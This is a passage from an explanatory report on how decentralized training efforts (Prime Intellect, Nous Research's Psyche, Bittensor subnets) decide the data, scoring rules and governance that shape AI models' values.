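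One possible reason is the model's size. During INTELLECT-2, contributors' machines took about 14 minutes on average to download each new set of weights, which was 62 gigabytes. INTELLECT-3's weights would take up about 212 gigabytes at the same precision, so downloading them over the same connections would have taken about 48 minutes. A training step took only about 25 minutes, so contributors would have worked with weights that were a couple of steps old. The system could probably have tolerated that, because it discarded an answer only if more than eight successive versions of the model had generated parts of it.

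The tasks may have been a bigger obstacle. Contributors' machines ran the programs INTELLECT-2 wrote, and the team warned that harder coding tasks would need stronger isolation. INTELLECT-3 worked on whole software projects, with thousands of isolated environments running at once. Prime Intellect may have found these environments easier to manage on hardware it controlled. In INTELLECT-3's cluster, 44 of the 60 machines used for reinforcement learning generated answers, which contributors' machines had done for INTELLECT-2.

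The company's earlier case for decentralization also rested on the computing power that contributors bring. In the INTELLECT-1 report, Jaghouar and colleagues argued that centralised AI creates "significant points of control" and that open-source AI is the best counterweight. Open-source developers lacked the GPUs to compete, they argued, but could get them by pooling machines around the world. They gave the example of Bitcoin, whose network grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years. By this argument, a developer that can get a large enough cluster some other way no longer needs contributors.

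Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on one cluster but still released its weights, training software and environments, all of which outsiders can reuse. How much outsiders can inspect depends more on the starting model than on the hardware. INTELLECT-1 is the most open of the three models because Prime Intellect trained it from scratch and could publish the pretraining data and checkpoints from the training run. INTELLECT-2 started from an Alibaba model and INTELLECT-3 from a Z.ai model, so the published recipes cover only the training Prime Intellect added. Outsiders can inspect the reward used in that training but can't get the pretraining text from Prime Intellect.

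There is still a good argument for spreading out the hardware. A company that owns or rents the whole cluster can stop publishing its models at any time, and people who have never pooled their machines would have trouble replacing it. A working network of contributors could carry on without the company. INTELLECT-2's network could not yet do so because it relied on Prime Intellect's server and training cluster.

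### Refusals and safety

None of the three technical reports contains a refusal policy, a description of safety training or a safety evaluation. The closest to a safety evaluation is INTELLECT-1's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. That score rose from 35.47 to 42.16 after post-training. INTELLECT-3's six tests cover maths, programming, science and general knowledge. The INTELLECT-3 report discusses security at some length, but the aim is to protect the computers from code that the model writes.

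A model will refuse some requests and answer others even if its developer has written no refusal policy. INTELLECT-2 probably refuses much of what its base model, QwQ-32B, refuses, and INTELLECT-3 has learned from DeepSeek's example answers. So a developer who doesn't set a refusal policy mostly leaves the decision to whoever trained the earlier model, who may not have had the new model's users in mind.

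A small research team could reasonably defend this. INTELLECT-1 was well behind the best models of its time, as its developers acknowledged, so a safety evaluation might have found little to worry about. People who wanted a more cautious model could also retrain the published weights. The defence is weaker for INTELLECT-3, because Prime Intellect offered it to the public through a chat website on the day of its release, and people who only use the website can't retrain the model.

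Prime Intellect's statements about values are mostly about who gets to build AI. In the launch post, the company looks forward to a time when "every company can be an AI company" and objects to relying on "obscure models hidden behind the APIs" of large firms. None of the three training recipes includes a step for finding out the "collective human values" that the company mentioned in its founding announcement.

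### Ownership and votes

The three reports also mention no vote by contributors on the data, the objective or the release. During INTELLECT-2, a blockchain ledger recorded who owned the run and what each contributor had done. The ledger's stated uses were to secure messages between machines and credit people for their work, though Prime Intellect could also have used it to give each contributor a vote, for example on the next dataset. Jaghouar and colleagues planned to replace the central server with a peer-to-peer system. That would have made the network harder to shut down, but the owner of a run would still have chosen its reward.

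In the INTELLECT-1 report, Jaghouar and colleagues cite the blockchains Bitcoin and Ethereum to show that payment can attract enormous amounts of computing power. Some people admire Ethereum for its open governance, but Jaghouar and colleagues don't propose governing models in the same way. Senghaas and colleagues give the organisation's name as "Prime Intellect, Inc.", so it is legally a corporation, and the reports describe no role for contributors in running it.

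The reports call the models open source but name no licence for the weights. Anyone planning to build on a model would have to check the terms on its download page.

In 2026, Prime Intellect turned to helping other organisations train models. It introduced Lab in February as a platform for "training your own models" and released it in May. In the INTELLECT-3 launch post, Prime Intellect had described Lab as a hosted way to run large-scale reinforcement learning without managing the hardware. It had also promised further training of INTELLECT-3 and a later release, but the list of its posts up to 5 June 2026 includes no newer INTELLECT model.

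Lab customers can write their own rewards, so a hospital and a church could train assistants that answer the question about assisted dying differently, without Prime Intellect having to agree with either answer. Both would need money and technical staff, and most customers would start from a model that someone else had pretrained. On 4 June 2026, Prime Intellect announced that it had joined the Nemotron Coalition, led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, to advance open frontier models, and published a post about post-training NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 on Lab. Customers who post-train Nemotron 3 choose the reward for a model whose pretraining data NVIDIA has already chosen.

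## Who decides what is trained on Psyche?

Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster for INTELLECT-3, but Nous Research kept training over the internet. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research writes that smart contracts on the Solana blockchain coordinate its runs "with no human intermediary". A smart contract is a blockchain program that many computers run, checking each other's results so that no single computer can falsify them. Whether the claim holds depends on which decisions the contract handles and which ones people make.

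### The contract and the run creator

In Nous Research's design, the coordinator is a smart contract that moves a training run from phase to phase using settings someone chose earlier.

| Point in a run | What the contract does | What someone has to set |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Keeps the list of participants | Who may be on the list |
| Start | Waits until enough machines connect | The minimum number |
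| Training | Assigns slices of data at random | The datasets and their proportions |
| Machine failure | Removes a machine after enough failed health checks | How many failures are enough |
| End of an epoch | Starts a phase in which some machines save the model | The number of steps in an epoch |

The datasets affect the model's values far more than settings such as quantize_1bit, which only turns on extra compression. If a run creator replaced web pages with sermons, the coordinator would still wait for enough machines, assign the text at random and move the run from one epoch to the next, but the resulting model would probably continue a question about assisted dying very differently.

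Nous Research designed Psyche to let more than one party create training runs. In January 2025, it wrote that any participant, or a smaller group of trusted ones, could train models, and that participants could keep data private by running their own data servers. But it doesn't explain in its posts who can create a run, pause it, or change its settings partway through.

Prime Intellect's team changed INTELLECT-1's data mix for the last fifth of its training. A Psyche run creator who could change that setting during a run could redirect a model without admitting or removing any machines. Changing the contract itself would be another way to do this, because whoever publishes a program on Solana can keep the right to replace it with a new version.

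The run creator has less power over release, because every contributor's machine holds a full copy of the current weights. If Nous Research wanted to keep a finished model private, it would have to trust all those contributors not to publish it. Pluralis did not have this problem with Agora, because each contributor's machine held only one stage of the model.

Nous Research still has considerable control over the official copy. Selected machines upload the model to Hugging Face after each epoch and send its address to the coordinator. The Consilience models are in a Hugging Face account called Psyche Foundation, whose members include Nous's chief scientist, Bowen Peng, and its chief technology officer, Jeffrey Quesnelle. A contributor could publish a rival copy, but most people would probably download the official one.

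### Is entry still screened?

OAK Research's *Nous Research and Psyche, the open-source, decentralized AI revolution* calls the early network "semi-permissioned" because Nous Research had to approve contributors. Contributors also needed powerful hardware. In *Doing a new 5090 build*, a thread on the company's forum last active in October 2025, someone building a computer around a powerful gaming GPU asked about the odds of contributing and was told that the test network was taking on groups with 64 H100s for now and would accommodate smaller contributions over time.

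Screening appears to have continued into 2026. *Covenant-72B*, a March 2026 paper about a rival training run, describes Psyche's pretraining run as "whitelisted", meaning only approved participants could join. In July 2026, Nous Research's architecture post still described a network that would begin on a "permissioned testnet". That is weaker evidence, because the company may not have updated an old post.

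Screening contributors no longer looks technically necessary at this scale. *Covenant-72B* reports pretraining a 72-billion-parameter model, nearly twice the size of Psyche's first, with participation open to anyone who met the requirements. Nous Research may still have good reasons to screen, particularly as it had not finished its own method for catching bad updates. But the longer it screens, the more its choice of contributors becomes a lasting part of how Psyche works.

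### The choices behind Consilience

Nous Research planned to train Consilience, its 40-billion-parameter base model, on 20 trillion tokens. FineWeb, a collection of English web pages, would supply 14 trillion of them. FineWeb-2, which covers other languages, would supply 4 trillion after the company removed some of the less common languages. The Stack V2, a collection of computer code, contains about 0.2 trillion tokens, so the company planned to repeat it until it made up 1 trillion.

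These amounts add up to 19 trillion, presumably because of rounding or further repetition. English web pages account for almost three-quarters of that total, and all other human languages together for about a fifth. Nous Research wanted the model to represent "the entirety of the creative output of humanity", but a collection that is mostly English web pages represents people who write online in English much better than it represents anyone else.

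Removing less common languages widens this gap. Nous Research doesn't name the languages or give a reason. The reason may well have been practical, because a model learns little from a language with very few pages, and those pages are often of poor quality. But people who speak a removed language will find the model harder to use, and harder to retrain in their language later. The removal also excludes what they have written about their own lives. The model may still learn how a small community regards assisted dying, but mainly from outsiders writing in a more widely spoken language.

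When Nous Research chose FineWeb, it was deciding on content as well as language. Prime Intellect had relied mostly on the educational pages in FineWeb-Edu, whereas Nous took the broader collection, so Consilience would be trained on more of the web's arguments, advertising, fiction and abuse. A broad collection leaves more viewpoints for whoever does the post-training to work with, but it also gives the most weight to whatever people post most often.

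The code probably has the least effect on the model's values. Repeating it five times makes the model better at programming but leaves less training for prose. The repetition suggests that the company expected programmers to be important users, but it is weak evidence of how the model would discuss a contested question.

Nous Research's plan to release Consilience both with and without annealing, the final stage of training on selected data, also bears on values. Data chosen to raise benchmark scores probably favours clear explanations and correct answers, so a model that finishes on it may be less likely to continue a prompt as a sermon or a rant. Many users would welcome that, but others might want the sermon, for instance to write a convincing preacher in a novel. Releasing both versions would have let users choose.

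The company picked a model size that it said could run on a 3090, a gaming GPU from 2020. It also decided against a mixture-of-experts design, although it borrowed another part of the model's architecture from DeepSeek's V3, which is a mixture of experts. Someone with one gaming GPU might therefore be able to run the finished model at home, even though contributing to the training run took 64 H100s.

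There are reasonable arguments for all of these choices. But Nous Research says on its website that it builds infrastructure for "distributed, unbiased training", and distributing the machines doesn't remove bias from a dataset. If 1,000 people had lent GPUs to Consilience, English web pages would still have made up three-quarters of the planned data.

### The end of the run

Nous Research moved on from Consilience in *The Next Phase of Psyche*. The company said the run had shown that training over the internet could work at this scale, and it was now "moving from provability to performance". It presented the decision as its own and mentioned no vote or consultation with contributors. It also did not mention the annealed version it had promised.

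The announcement doesn't state how many tokens Consilience was trained on. Nous Research calls it the largest distributed pretraining run ever by both parameters and dataset size. If dataset size means the tokens actually used, the claim implies that Consilience passed INTELLECT-1's 1 trillion, but if it means the tokens planned, the claim doesn't show how far the run got.

Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that in a later run, 24 Psyche nodes processed an average of 144,000 tokens per second while training a 36-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 1 trillion tokens would take about 80 days and 20 trillion about 4.4 years. This is only a rough guide, since Consilience may have had more or faster machines, but finishing the plan would probably have required a much larger network.

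The two most recently updated Consilience 40B models on the Psyche Foundation page date from 1 and 14 August 2025. *Covenant-72B* describes the run as "ongoing" in March 2026, but that was probably out of date. The paper's team tested the 14 August model and reported that their own model far outperformed earlier decentralized models.

Nous Research had a fair case for stopping the run, since a mediocre model that took years to finish would serve few people and the machines could do something more useful. But the company had the power to end a run with a published plan of 20 trillion tokens and explain its reasons afterwards. A contributor who had joined because of the plan to release two versions had no formal way to object.

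### New data and a borrowed base model

After Consilience, Nous Research used Psyche to compare data mixes for its future models. Its announcement lists six collections, with more to come. They include FineWeb-Edu and a filtered version of FineWeb-2, as well as text from PDF files and specialised sets for code and mathematics. The company had chosen not to use specialised datasets for Consilience, but now turned to them to "perfect a training recipe".

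The model names suggest what the company compared. By October 2025, the Psyche Foundation account held several models of about 4 billion parameters with names such as "dm-fwedu-dclm-stack-nmath". "Dm" presumably stands for data mix, and the rest appears to list the datasets: FineWeb-Edu, a web collection called DCLM, code and mathematics. The six mixes named on the page combine these datasets and the PDFs in different ways. None of the names appears to include the multilingual collection.

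Whoever runs such a comparison must first decide what counts as a better mix. If the test is a maths exam, a mix with more mathematical pages will probably win. A team that instead measured how many positions on assisted dying a model can explain well might choose a different mix. Nous Research speaks of finding "optimal conditions" but doesn't say which tests would identify them. The owners of the machines on Psyche could train every candidate model without having any say in how the winner is chosen.

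Nous Research said it was building its next Hermes assistant on ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B because the model was small enough to run on a personal computer, could handle very long texts, and was better than Meta's Llama models at reasoning and using tools. Nous Research did not discuss the views or habits that Hermes might inherit from ByteDance's data. Its post-training would give Hermes its assistant behaviour, but neither Nous Research nor Psyche's contributors had designed the model's pretraining.

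### "No human intermediary"

The phrase is roughly accurate about the steps within a run. No employee has to tell each machine which text to process or announce the start of the next epoch. Because the contract draws the random numbers, an organiser can't easily give favoured contributors particular data. Anyone can look up the contract's transactions on Solana, so the record of who took part would also be hard to falsify.

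That record leaves out most of what shapes the model. The machines send their weight changes directly to each other, outside the blockchain. The transactions can show that a run entered its training phase, but not why Nous Research removed a language or what it hoped to achieve with a dataset.

People also make decisions before and after the automated steps. Nous Research chose the data and the starting models, approved contributors, and closed Consilience when its plans changed.

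Kryś and colleagues distinguish centralisation in synchronising the model from centralisation in directing the GPUs. Psyche needs no single server to synchronise the model, because its machines exchange results among themselves. Software does the routine work of directing the GPUs, but a company controls admission. Kryś and colleagues describe contribution as "trustless" only if no central authority has to approve it, so contribution to a whitelisted run is not trustless.

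A run with no human in charge would also be difficult to correct. Kryś and colleagues warn that oversight would become much harder if training no longer had a single point of control. If contributors found halfway through a run that a dataset contained thousands of people's medical records, they would want someone to be able to stop the run and replace the data. The network could give that power to a company, an elected committee or a vote of contributors, but a contract that only counts machines and training steps could not detect the problem.

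### Hermes 4.3, trained twice

Nous Research trained its next assistant, Hermes 4.3, twice, which allows a useful comparison between centralized and decentralized training. It first trained the ByteDance model centrally, following the recipe of the earlier Hermes 4. It then trained the model again on 24 Psyche nodes in data centres connected over the open internet. The centralized run used AdamW, a standard optimizer, and the Psyche run used the company's DisTrO.

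Both versions had the same run creator and starting model, and Nous Research presents them as the same model trained by two methods. If moving training onto a network changed a model's behaviour by itself, the two versions should differ. Nous Research's *Hermes 4.3*, the page from which people download the model, gives scores for both on twelve tests. These are six of them:

| Test | What it covers | Psyche | Centralized |
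|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 77.9 | 73.9 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 87.7 | 86.5 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about short stories | 69.7 | 64.7 |
| OBQA | Elementary science | 96.6 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The Psyche version scored higher on all twelve, by an average of 2.2 points. This is good evidence that training over the internet did not ruin the model. Nous Research says earlier runs produced similar results but gives no figures.

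The result is weaker evidence that Psyche trains better models. All twelve tests were run on the same two models, so a single lucky training run could raise every score at once. One version is therefore more likely to win all twelve by chance than the roughly 1 in 2,000 expected if the tests were independent and the methods equally good. Some of the differences are also small. The four-point gap on IFEval, which has about 500 prompts, amounts to roughly 20 prompts. Nous Research would need to repeat each run several times to show how much the scores vary by chance.

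Even a repeatable difference might not be caused by decentralization, because the two runs differed in location, optimizer and how they split the work between GPUs. A third version, trained with DisTrO inside one data centre, would help separate these causes. If it matched the Psyche version, the optimizer would be the more likely explanation.

The comparison is even less informative about values, because nearly all the tests measure skills. IFEval comes closest to measuring behaviour, but it tests whether a model follows instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Two models could get the same score on every test in the table and still take different positions on assisted dying.

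Nous Research measures refusals with RefusalBench, a set of requests that other models commonly decline. Hermes 4.3 answered 74.60% of them without step-by-step reasoning and 72.29% with it. The earlier Hermes 4 70B, which started from a Llama model, answered 49.07% without reasoning and 59.50% with it. The page gives only one pair of figures for Hermes 4.3 and no separate score for the centralized version, so the two versions can't be compared on refusals.

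That missing score could show what caused the increase. Between the two releases, Nous Research changed the starting model, enlarged the training set and moved to Psyche. If the centralized Hermes 4.3 also answers about 73% of the requests, the network had little effect on the increase, and the new starting model or data is the likely cause. If it answers closer to 55%, Psyche's training method is worth investigating.

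Outsiders can investigate this because Nous Research released the centralized version's weights and evaluation files along with the Psyche model. A researcher could run RefusalBench on both versions, then ask each a few hundred contested questions many times over. One plausible reason to expect a difference is that DisTrO delays the smaller parts of each update, so what a machine learns from rare material may take longer to reach the shared model. The effect may be tiny, and tests of maths and general knowledge would be unlikely to reveal it.

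If the two versions gave the same answers, that would support the idea that the model's values come from the starting model and the training recipe, regardless of where the GPUs are. A full test would also require training models with two different recipes on the same network. Nous Research wrote one recipe for Hermes 4.3 and used it for both versions.

### Psyche in 2026

In August 2026, Nous Research still listed Psyche among its products but more prominently promoted Hermes Agent, a program released in February that carries out tasks on a user's server. The company's list of releases credits only Hermes 4.3 to Psyche. The descriptions of two models placed above it, one for programming contests and one for mathematics, don't mention the network. The list includes no model that an outside group trained on Psyche.

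Nous Research's forum has a board, *Psyche Network Training Runs*, where contributors could discuss what to train, but hardly anyone has used it. In March 2026 it held two topics. One introduced the board, and the other, "Psyche's Next Training Run", had received 208 views and no replies in a year. An October 2025 post called "Psyche - Future Directions" also had no replies by May 2026, when it was still the newest item in the company's *Updates & Announcements*.

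Questions about taking part did get replies. A thread on the same forum about contributing to a mining pool got six, and the one about the gaming GPU got four. These numbers are tiny, and contributors may discuss datasets elsewhere, such as in chat groups. Still, the replies are consistent with the network so far giving people ways to supply computing power but no formal way to propose a dataset or an objective.

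A token that carried votes on training runs could change who decides. Nous Research has promised "cryptographic incentive mechanisms" to reward GPU owners. Its posts on Psyche don't describe a token with votes, and rewards for supplying GPUs need not include them. If the company did add token votes, contributors might gain a say over the data for the first time, but investors who had never supplied a GPU could outvote them.

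## How do scoring rules in Bittensor subnets decide what models learn?

Psyche's software assigns contributors the data they train on. Bittensor subnets instead pay miners for high scores and largely let them choose how to achieve them. The person who writes the scoring rule can therefore shape a model without giving any miner an instruction.

### From the owner's code to a miner's pay

Before a miner joins a subnet, the subnet's owner has already defined the task, how validators send it to miners, and the code that scores their work. According to Learn Bittensor's *Incentive Mechanism*, the owner designs and maintains the rules, validators run them, and the blockchain pays out based on the scores. A subnet can have up to 64 validators and 192 miners, according to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*.

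Macrocosmos, a company that operates several subnets, writes in a white paper that owners determine what a subnet produces by defining the competition and the evaluation criteria. On its website, it says instead that validators judge quality by "a standard agreed by the community". These accounts can both be true if an owner consults people before setting the criteria, but only the owner's agreement is required.

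The owner receives 18% of the subnet's rewards. Miners and validators split the rest equally, so each group gets 41%. To divide the miners' part, the blockchain collects a weight from each validator for each miner and combines the weights by a procedure called Yuma Consensus. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* gives the central rule, which sets a ceiling on the weight that miner j can receive:

ceiling for j = the largest w for which Σᵢ Sᵢ·[Wᵢⱼ ≥ w] ≥ κ

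Sᵢ is validator i's share of the stake, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight it gives the miner. The square bracket equals 1 if that weight is at least w and 0 otherwise. The threshold κ (kappa) is normally 0.5, so a weight counts in full only if validators with at least half the stake support it. The blockchain cuts, or "clips", any part of a weight above the ceiling.

Three validators score Ana's work:

| Share of stake | Weight given to Ana | Weight after clipping |
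|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 25% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 15% | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Validators with only 40% of the stake support a score of 0.7, while every validator supports at least 0.2, so 0.2 becomes the ceiling. Without clipping, Ana's stake-weighted score would be 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40. Clipping halves it to 0.20, and her pay depends on how that compares with the other miners' scores.

The rule only lowers weights. If the largest validator gave Ana 0.7 and the other two gave her 0.2, the ceiling would be 0.7, the other two weights would stay at 0.2, and her score would be 0.50. A validator with most of the stake can therefore block a high score on its own but can't fully impose one.

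The outcome depends on the threshold as well as the stakes. At κ = 0.4, the two smaller validators would have had just enough stake to keep their score of 0.7 from being clipped. Subnet owners cannot make that change themselves, because only Bittensor's root governance can set the *kappa* parameter.

The validators who gave Ana 0.7 may also lose money, since a setting called the bonds penalty reduces their reward for weights above the ceiling. But a validator who spots a good miner before the others do can still profit once they agree, because a validator's claim on a miner's success builds up gradually, typically with 10% from its latest weights and 90% from earlier ones.

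Bittensor's designers built Yuma Consensus to stop a minority of validators from colluding to overpay miners they favor. Like the scheme in the original white paper, it relies on honest validators holding most of the stake. It also assumes that honest validators give correct weights, which works for arithmetic. But suppose Ana's miner answers questions about assisted dying. The two smaller validators might sincerely prefer her balanced answers while the largest prefers refusals. Yuma Consensus would treat the smaller validators' disagreement with the largest the same way it treats collusion.

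Simulations by Bittensor's designers, reported in its documentation, suggest that the protection also weakens when scoring is a matter of judgement. When validators' weights don't vary, an honest group with 60% of the stake keeps its share if honest participants supply 60% of the useful work. When the weights typically vary by 40% of their average, honest participants must supply 73% of it.

### Subnet 9 and the choice of test text

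Bittensor's *Subnet 9*, an older documentation page, describes how the subnet first rewarded pretraining. Miners trained models of a set architecture and published them for validators to test. Validators measured each model's loss on random pages from Falcon RefinedWeb, a filtered web dataset, and the miners whose models had the lowest losses earned the money.

Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the word fragment that came next. A model that gave it 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 25% has a loss of 1.39. The calculation is the same for a medical textbook and a racist rant. Miners could train on anything, but the owner picked the text used for scoring, so training on Swahili sermons would have earned a miner money only if it helped the model predict that text.

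By late 2024, the subnet was running separate competitions for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Crucible Labs' *Bittensor Decentralized Training* (2024) notes that these competitions had mostly tested models against a single dataset and paid the winner nearly all of the rewards. Six miners took part. Macrocosmos, which operates the subnet, also changed the test datasets to improve the models, which changed the target for every miner at once.

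Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) write in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that winner-takes-all payment also encouraged miners to hoard models, presumably because a miner with a good one had little to gain from helping rivals. In their replacement, IOTA, miners train one model together and earn in proportion to their work. This pays them to cooperate but gives them no more say in what the shared model is for.

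Outside customers may soon decide what some models trained on IOTA's GPUs learn. At a Bittensor conference in September 2026, IOTA's team presented plans to let builders pretrain and post-train their own models on those GPUs, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026).

### How Gauntlet prices an update

On subnet 3, a team called Templar paid miners for improving a shared model step by step. Its scoring system, Gauntlet, comes from Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, whose authors include both Jacob Steeves and Sam Dare. Each miner trains on some data and uploads a compressed set of proposed weight changes. A validator then tries out the changes:

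LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

L is the loss, θ the model's current weights, Δ the miner's proposed change, and β a small number that limits how far the test moves the weights. D is a random sample from the training dataset. If Ana's update lowers the loss on that sample from 3.000 to 2.996, she scores 0.004. An update that makes the predictions worse gets a negative score.

These scores fluctuated from round to round, and the validators could test only five miners per round. So the validators ranked the miners they tested and turned the rankings into a long-run rating, much as online games rate their players.

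Miners can see each other's uploads, so Ana could try to copy someone else's. Gauntlet discourages this by assigning each miner its own slice of data. The validator checks whether the miner's update improves the model more on that slice than on random text, as it should if the miner trained on the slice. The validator averages the results of these checks over time and multiplies the miner's rating by that average. A miner who uploads late, uses the wrong format or falls out of step with the shared model loses a quarter of that multiplier each time, so five failures in a row would leave 0.75⁵, or about 24% of it.

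A miner's pay rises with the square of its lead over the lowest score, so doubling the lead quadruples the pay. Lidin and colleagues chose this rule so that someone with ten GPUs would combine them into one strong entry instead of registering ten weak ones. The rule also favours people who have more GPUs.

In the first run, only updates from the top 15 miners changed the model, and each had equal weight. Validators' combined scores determined miners' pay, but the validator with the most stake supplied the list of the top 15. Lidin and colleagues describe relying on one validator for the list as a simplification and say later versions could decentralize it.

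Gauntlet lets miners depart from the suggested training script, which Ana could not do on Psyche. She must train on her assigned slice but can add her own texts, such as arguments between doctors, priests and patients about assisted dying. However, the validator tests her update on FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages that Templar chose. If her additions make the update slightly less useful for predicting those pages, her rating drops, and once she falls out of the top 15, her texts have no effect on the model.

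Her additions would survive if they helped or did no measurable harm. Lidin and colleagues admit that a malicious update can go undetected, and a well-meant one could too.

The run produced a 1.2-billion-parameter model that scored 51.0 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. A model trained with the standard AdamW optimizer scored the same. In the first half of the run, the miners' model learned faster per step than the AdamW model, and Lidin and colleagues suspect that miners processed more data or tuned their settings. The miners seem to have been trying to raise their own scores, as the designers intended.

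### Covenant-72B

Templar's team, by then called Covenant AI, used Gauntlet again for a much larger model. *Covenant-72B* describes a base model of 72.7 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join the run without approval if they had at least eight B200s, but these data-centre GPUs are too expensive for Ana.

At least 70 participants contributed to the model over the run. In an average round, 24.4 participants submitted updates and Gauntlet, which accepts at most 20, used 16.9 of them. If each participant had only the minimum hardware, the average combined update came from about 135 GPUs. When 17 miners contribute, each supplies about 6% of the combined update, and the software scales down unusually large contributions so that no miner can dominate.

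The miners' machines trained alone for 30 steps, about 20 minutes, then exchanged results in about 70 seconds. Compression made the exchange this fast. From every block of 4,096 weight changes, a machine sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That took 896 bits per block, while sending every change at 32 bits would take 131,072, about 146 times as many. As in DeMo, each machine carried over what it had not sent to later rounds.

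The results were respectable for a model of this size:

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65B) | Llama 2 70B | Consilience 40B | INTELLECT-1 (10B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1 trillion |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 24.2 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 31.1 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 63.7 | 70.3 |
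| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 57.0 | 63.3 |

K2 and Llama 2 were trained in ordinary data centres. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so matching it doesn't put Covenant-72B near the best models of 2026. The table also resolves a question that Nous Research left open about Consilience, which apparently trained on 1.2 trillion of its planned 20 trillion tokens. Consilience's score on MMLU, which has four options per question, is about what guessing would produce.

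The data used at the end of training improved Covenant-72B's MMLU score considerably. The team first trained the model on 1.09 trillion tokens of DCLM, a web collection, after which it scored 62.5, below Llama 2. A final stage of about 14 billion tokens raised the score to 67.1, while HellaSwag fell slightly, from 81.4 to 80.6. About 27% of that stage was instruction data, 20% synthetic web text, 15% code and 13% mathematics, and the rest was ordinary web text.

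The team selected these datasets, converted them into tokens and put them online for miners to download. The paper describes no step at which miners could propose a dataset. Miners did slightly influence the learning rate schedule, because participation was lower than planned and the team kept the rate flat for longer to reach its token target.

Covenant AI's team did the post-training outside the market. It fine-tuned the model "offline" on another 14.8 billion tokens, so no miner earned anything for making Covenant-72B-Chat more honest or helpful. The examples came from open collections of conversations and instructions, along with code, maths, science and tasks for AI agents. The team kept only conversations with at least two messages and no written-out reasoning. It said it wanted to make the model suitable for interaction and able to handle longer texts.

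The chat model scored higher than K2's chat version on IFEval, which tests instruction following (64.7 to 45.5), but lower on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (63.9 to 79.0). None of its 13 reported benchmarks covers refusals, bias or truthfulness. As with INTELLECT-3, its tone on contested questions probably comes from the example conversations. The team released the base and chat models under the Apache licence, which lets other people retrain them.

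### Paying for good answers

Other subnets have paid for answers directly. Bittensor's *Code Walkthrough of Text Prompting Subnet* describes how validators on an early chat subnet sent miners a passage and asked for a summary. If a scoring rule compared these summaries with a reference text, miners would earn more for matching that text closely, even if it was unfair to the people it described.

Judging open-ended answers also invites cheating. Macrocosmos, which runs subnet 1, wrote in March 2025 that a more complex scoring method is more likely to attract exploits, and it experimented with having miners oversee one another. Subnet 1 has since moved away from chat. Macrocosmos' *Subnet 1 Apex* describes competitions in which miners submit solutions that run in a sealed environment, and the miner with the best score takes the full reward.

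Subnet 47, a newer subnet, pays miners for post-training, the stage that Covenant AI did itself. Miners improve Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model, on tasks "with deterministic outcomes", according to *Bittensor Subnet 47*. Validators can recompute the scores and audit samples of the work. The project plans to switch later to a checkpoint produced by subnet 3. It now links subnet 3 to the name Teutonic.ai, so Gauntlet may no longer be the scoring rule there.

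| Subnet | What earns money | What can go unrewarded |
|---|---|---|
| 9, before IOTA | The lowest loss on web text the owner chose | Whether the text is true or fair |
| 9, with IOTA | A larger share of the training work | Any view about what the model should become |
| 3, with Gauntlet | Punctual updates that lower the loss | Honesty, fairness and refusals |
| 1, current | The best-scoring submission in a competition | Qualities outside the competition's metrics |
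| 47 | Correct results on checkable tasks | Balance on questions with no correct result |

Subnet owners have good reason to prefer checkable tasks, since validators can agree on the scores and cheating is easier to catch. As a result, money goes to skills. Someone who wants to pay miners for a fair answer about assisted dying has to write a scoring rule that others will dispute and miners will try to exploit.

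### Is the scoring rule an alignment target?

Bittensor's guidance in *Understanding Incentive Mechanisms* comes close to treating scoring rules as an alignment target, meaning the behaviour or set of values that developers try to give an AI system. It tells owners that a subnet "has an objective function that it is continuously optimizing", and that the scoring model defines the quality of everything miners do, intended or not. It advises owners to make scores reflect users' preferences or desired outcomes.

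The comparison holds well for behaviour that the rule measures. Bittensor's design does not prevent a subnet from paying for honesty or fairness. If an owner paid for answers that lay out both sides of the assisted-dying debate, up to 192 miners would compete to produce them, and a miner whose model argued for one side would lose income. The owner could also run several scoring rules at once and set aside, say, 20% of the rewards for balance.

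The claim that scoring rules decide what models learn is less true of the models that subnets have actually trained. Gauntlet rewarded Covenant-72B's miners for predicting web pages, and a separate fine-tuning stage turned the result into an assistant. A model can predict arguments for and against assisted dying equally well, then learn from a few thousand example conversations to give only one side. The people who chose the conversations had more influence over which side the assistant gives than the people who designed Gauntlet.

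Scores also appear to affect income less than the theory suggests. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analyses almost two years of data from all active subnets and finds that stake strongly predicts earnings, while performance is only weakly rewarded. This is partly by design, because validators' rewards depend on stake. Some subnets may also reward performance well even though the correlation across the whole network is weak. Still, miners have less reason to pursue a target if reaching it barely changes what they earn.

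A scoring rule is an alignment target for the things it scores, provided that miners are actually paid according to their scores. The rest of the model's behaviour depends on the data, the starting model, and whatever shortcuts miners find profitable.

### Gaming and copying

Miners can raise their scores without doing what the owner wanted. They might store answers to questions they expect to see again, or send a partial result that the scoring code accepts as complete. Bittensor's guidance recommends random seeds supplied by validators and small variations in the inputs, and tells owners to expect frequent updates as new exploits appear.

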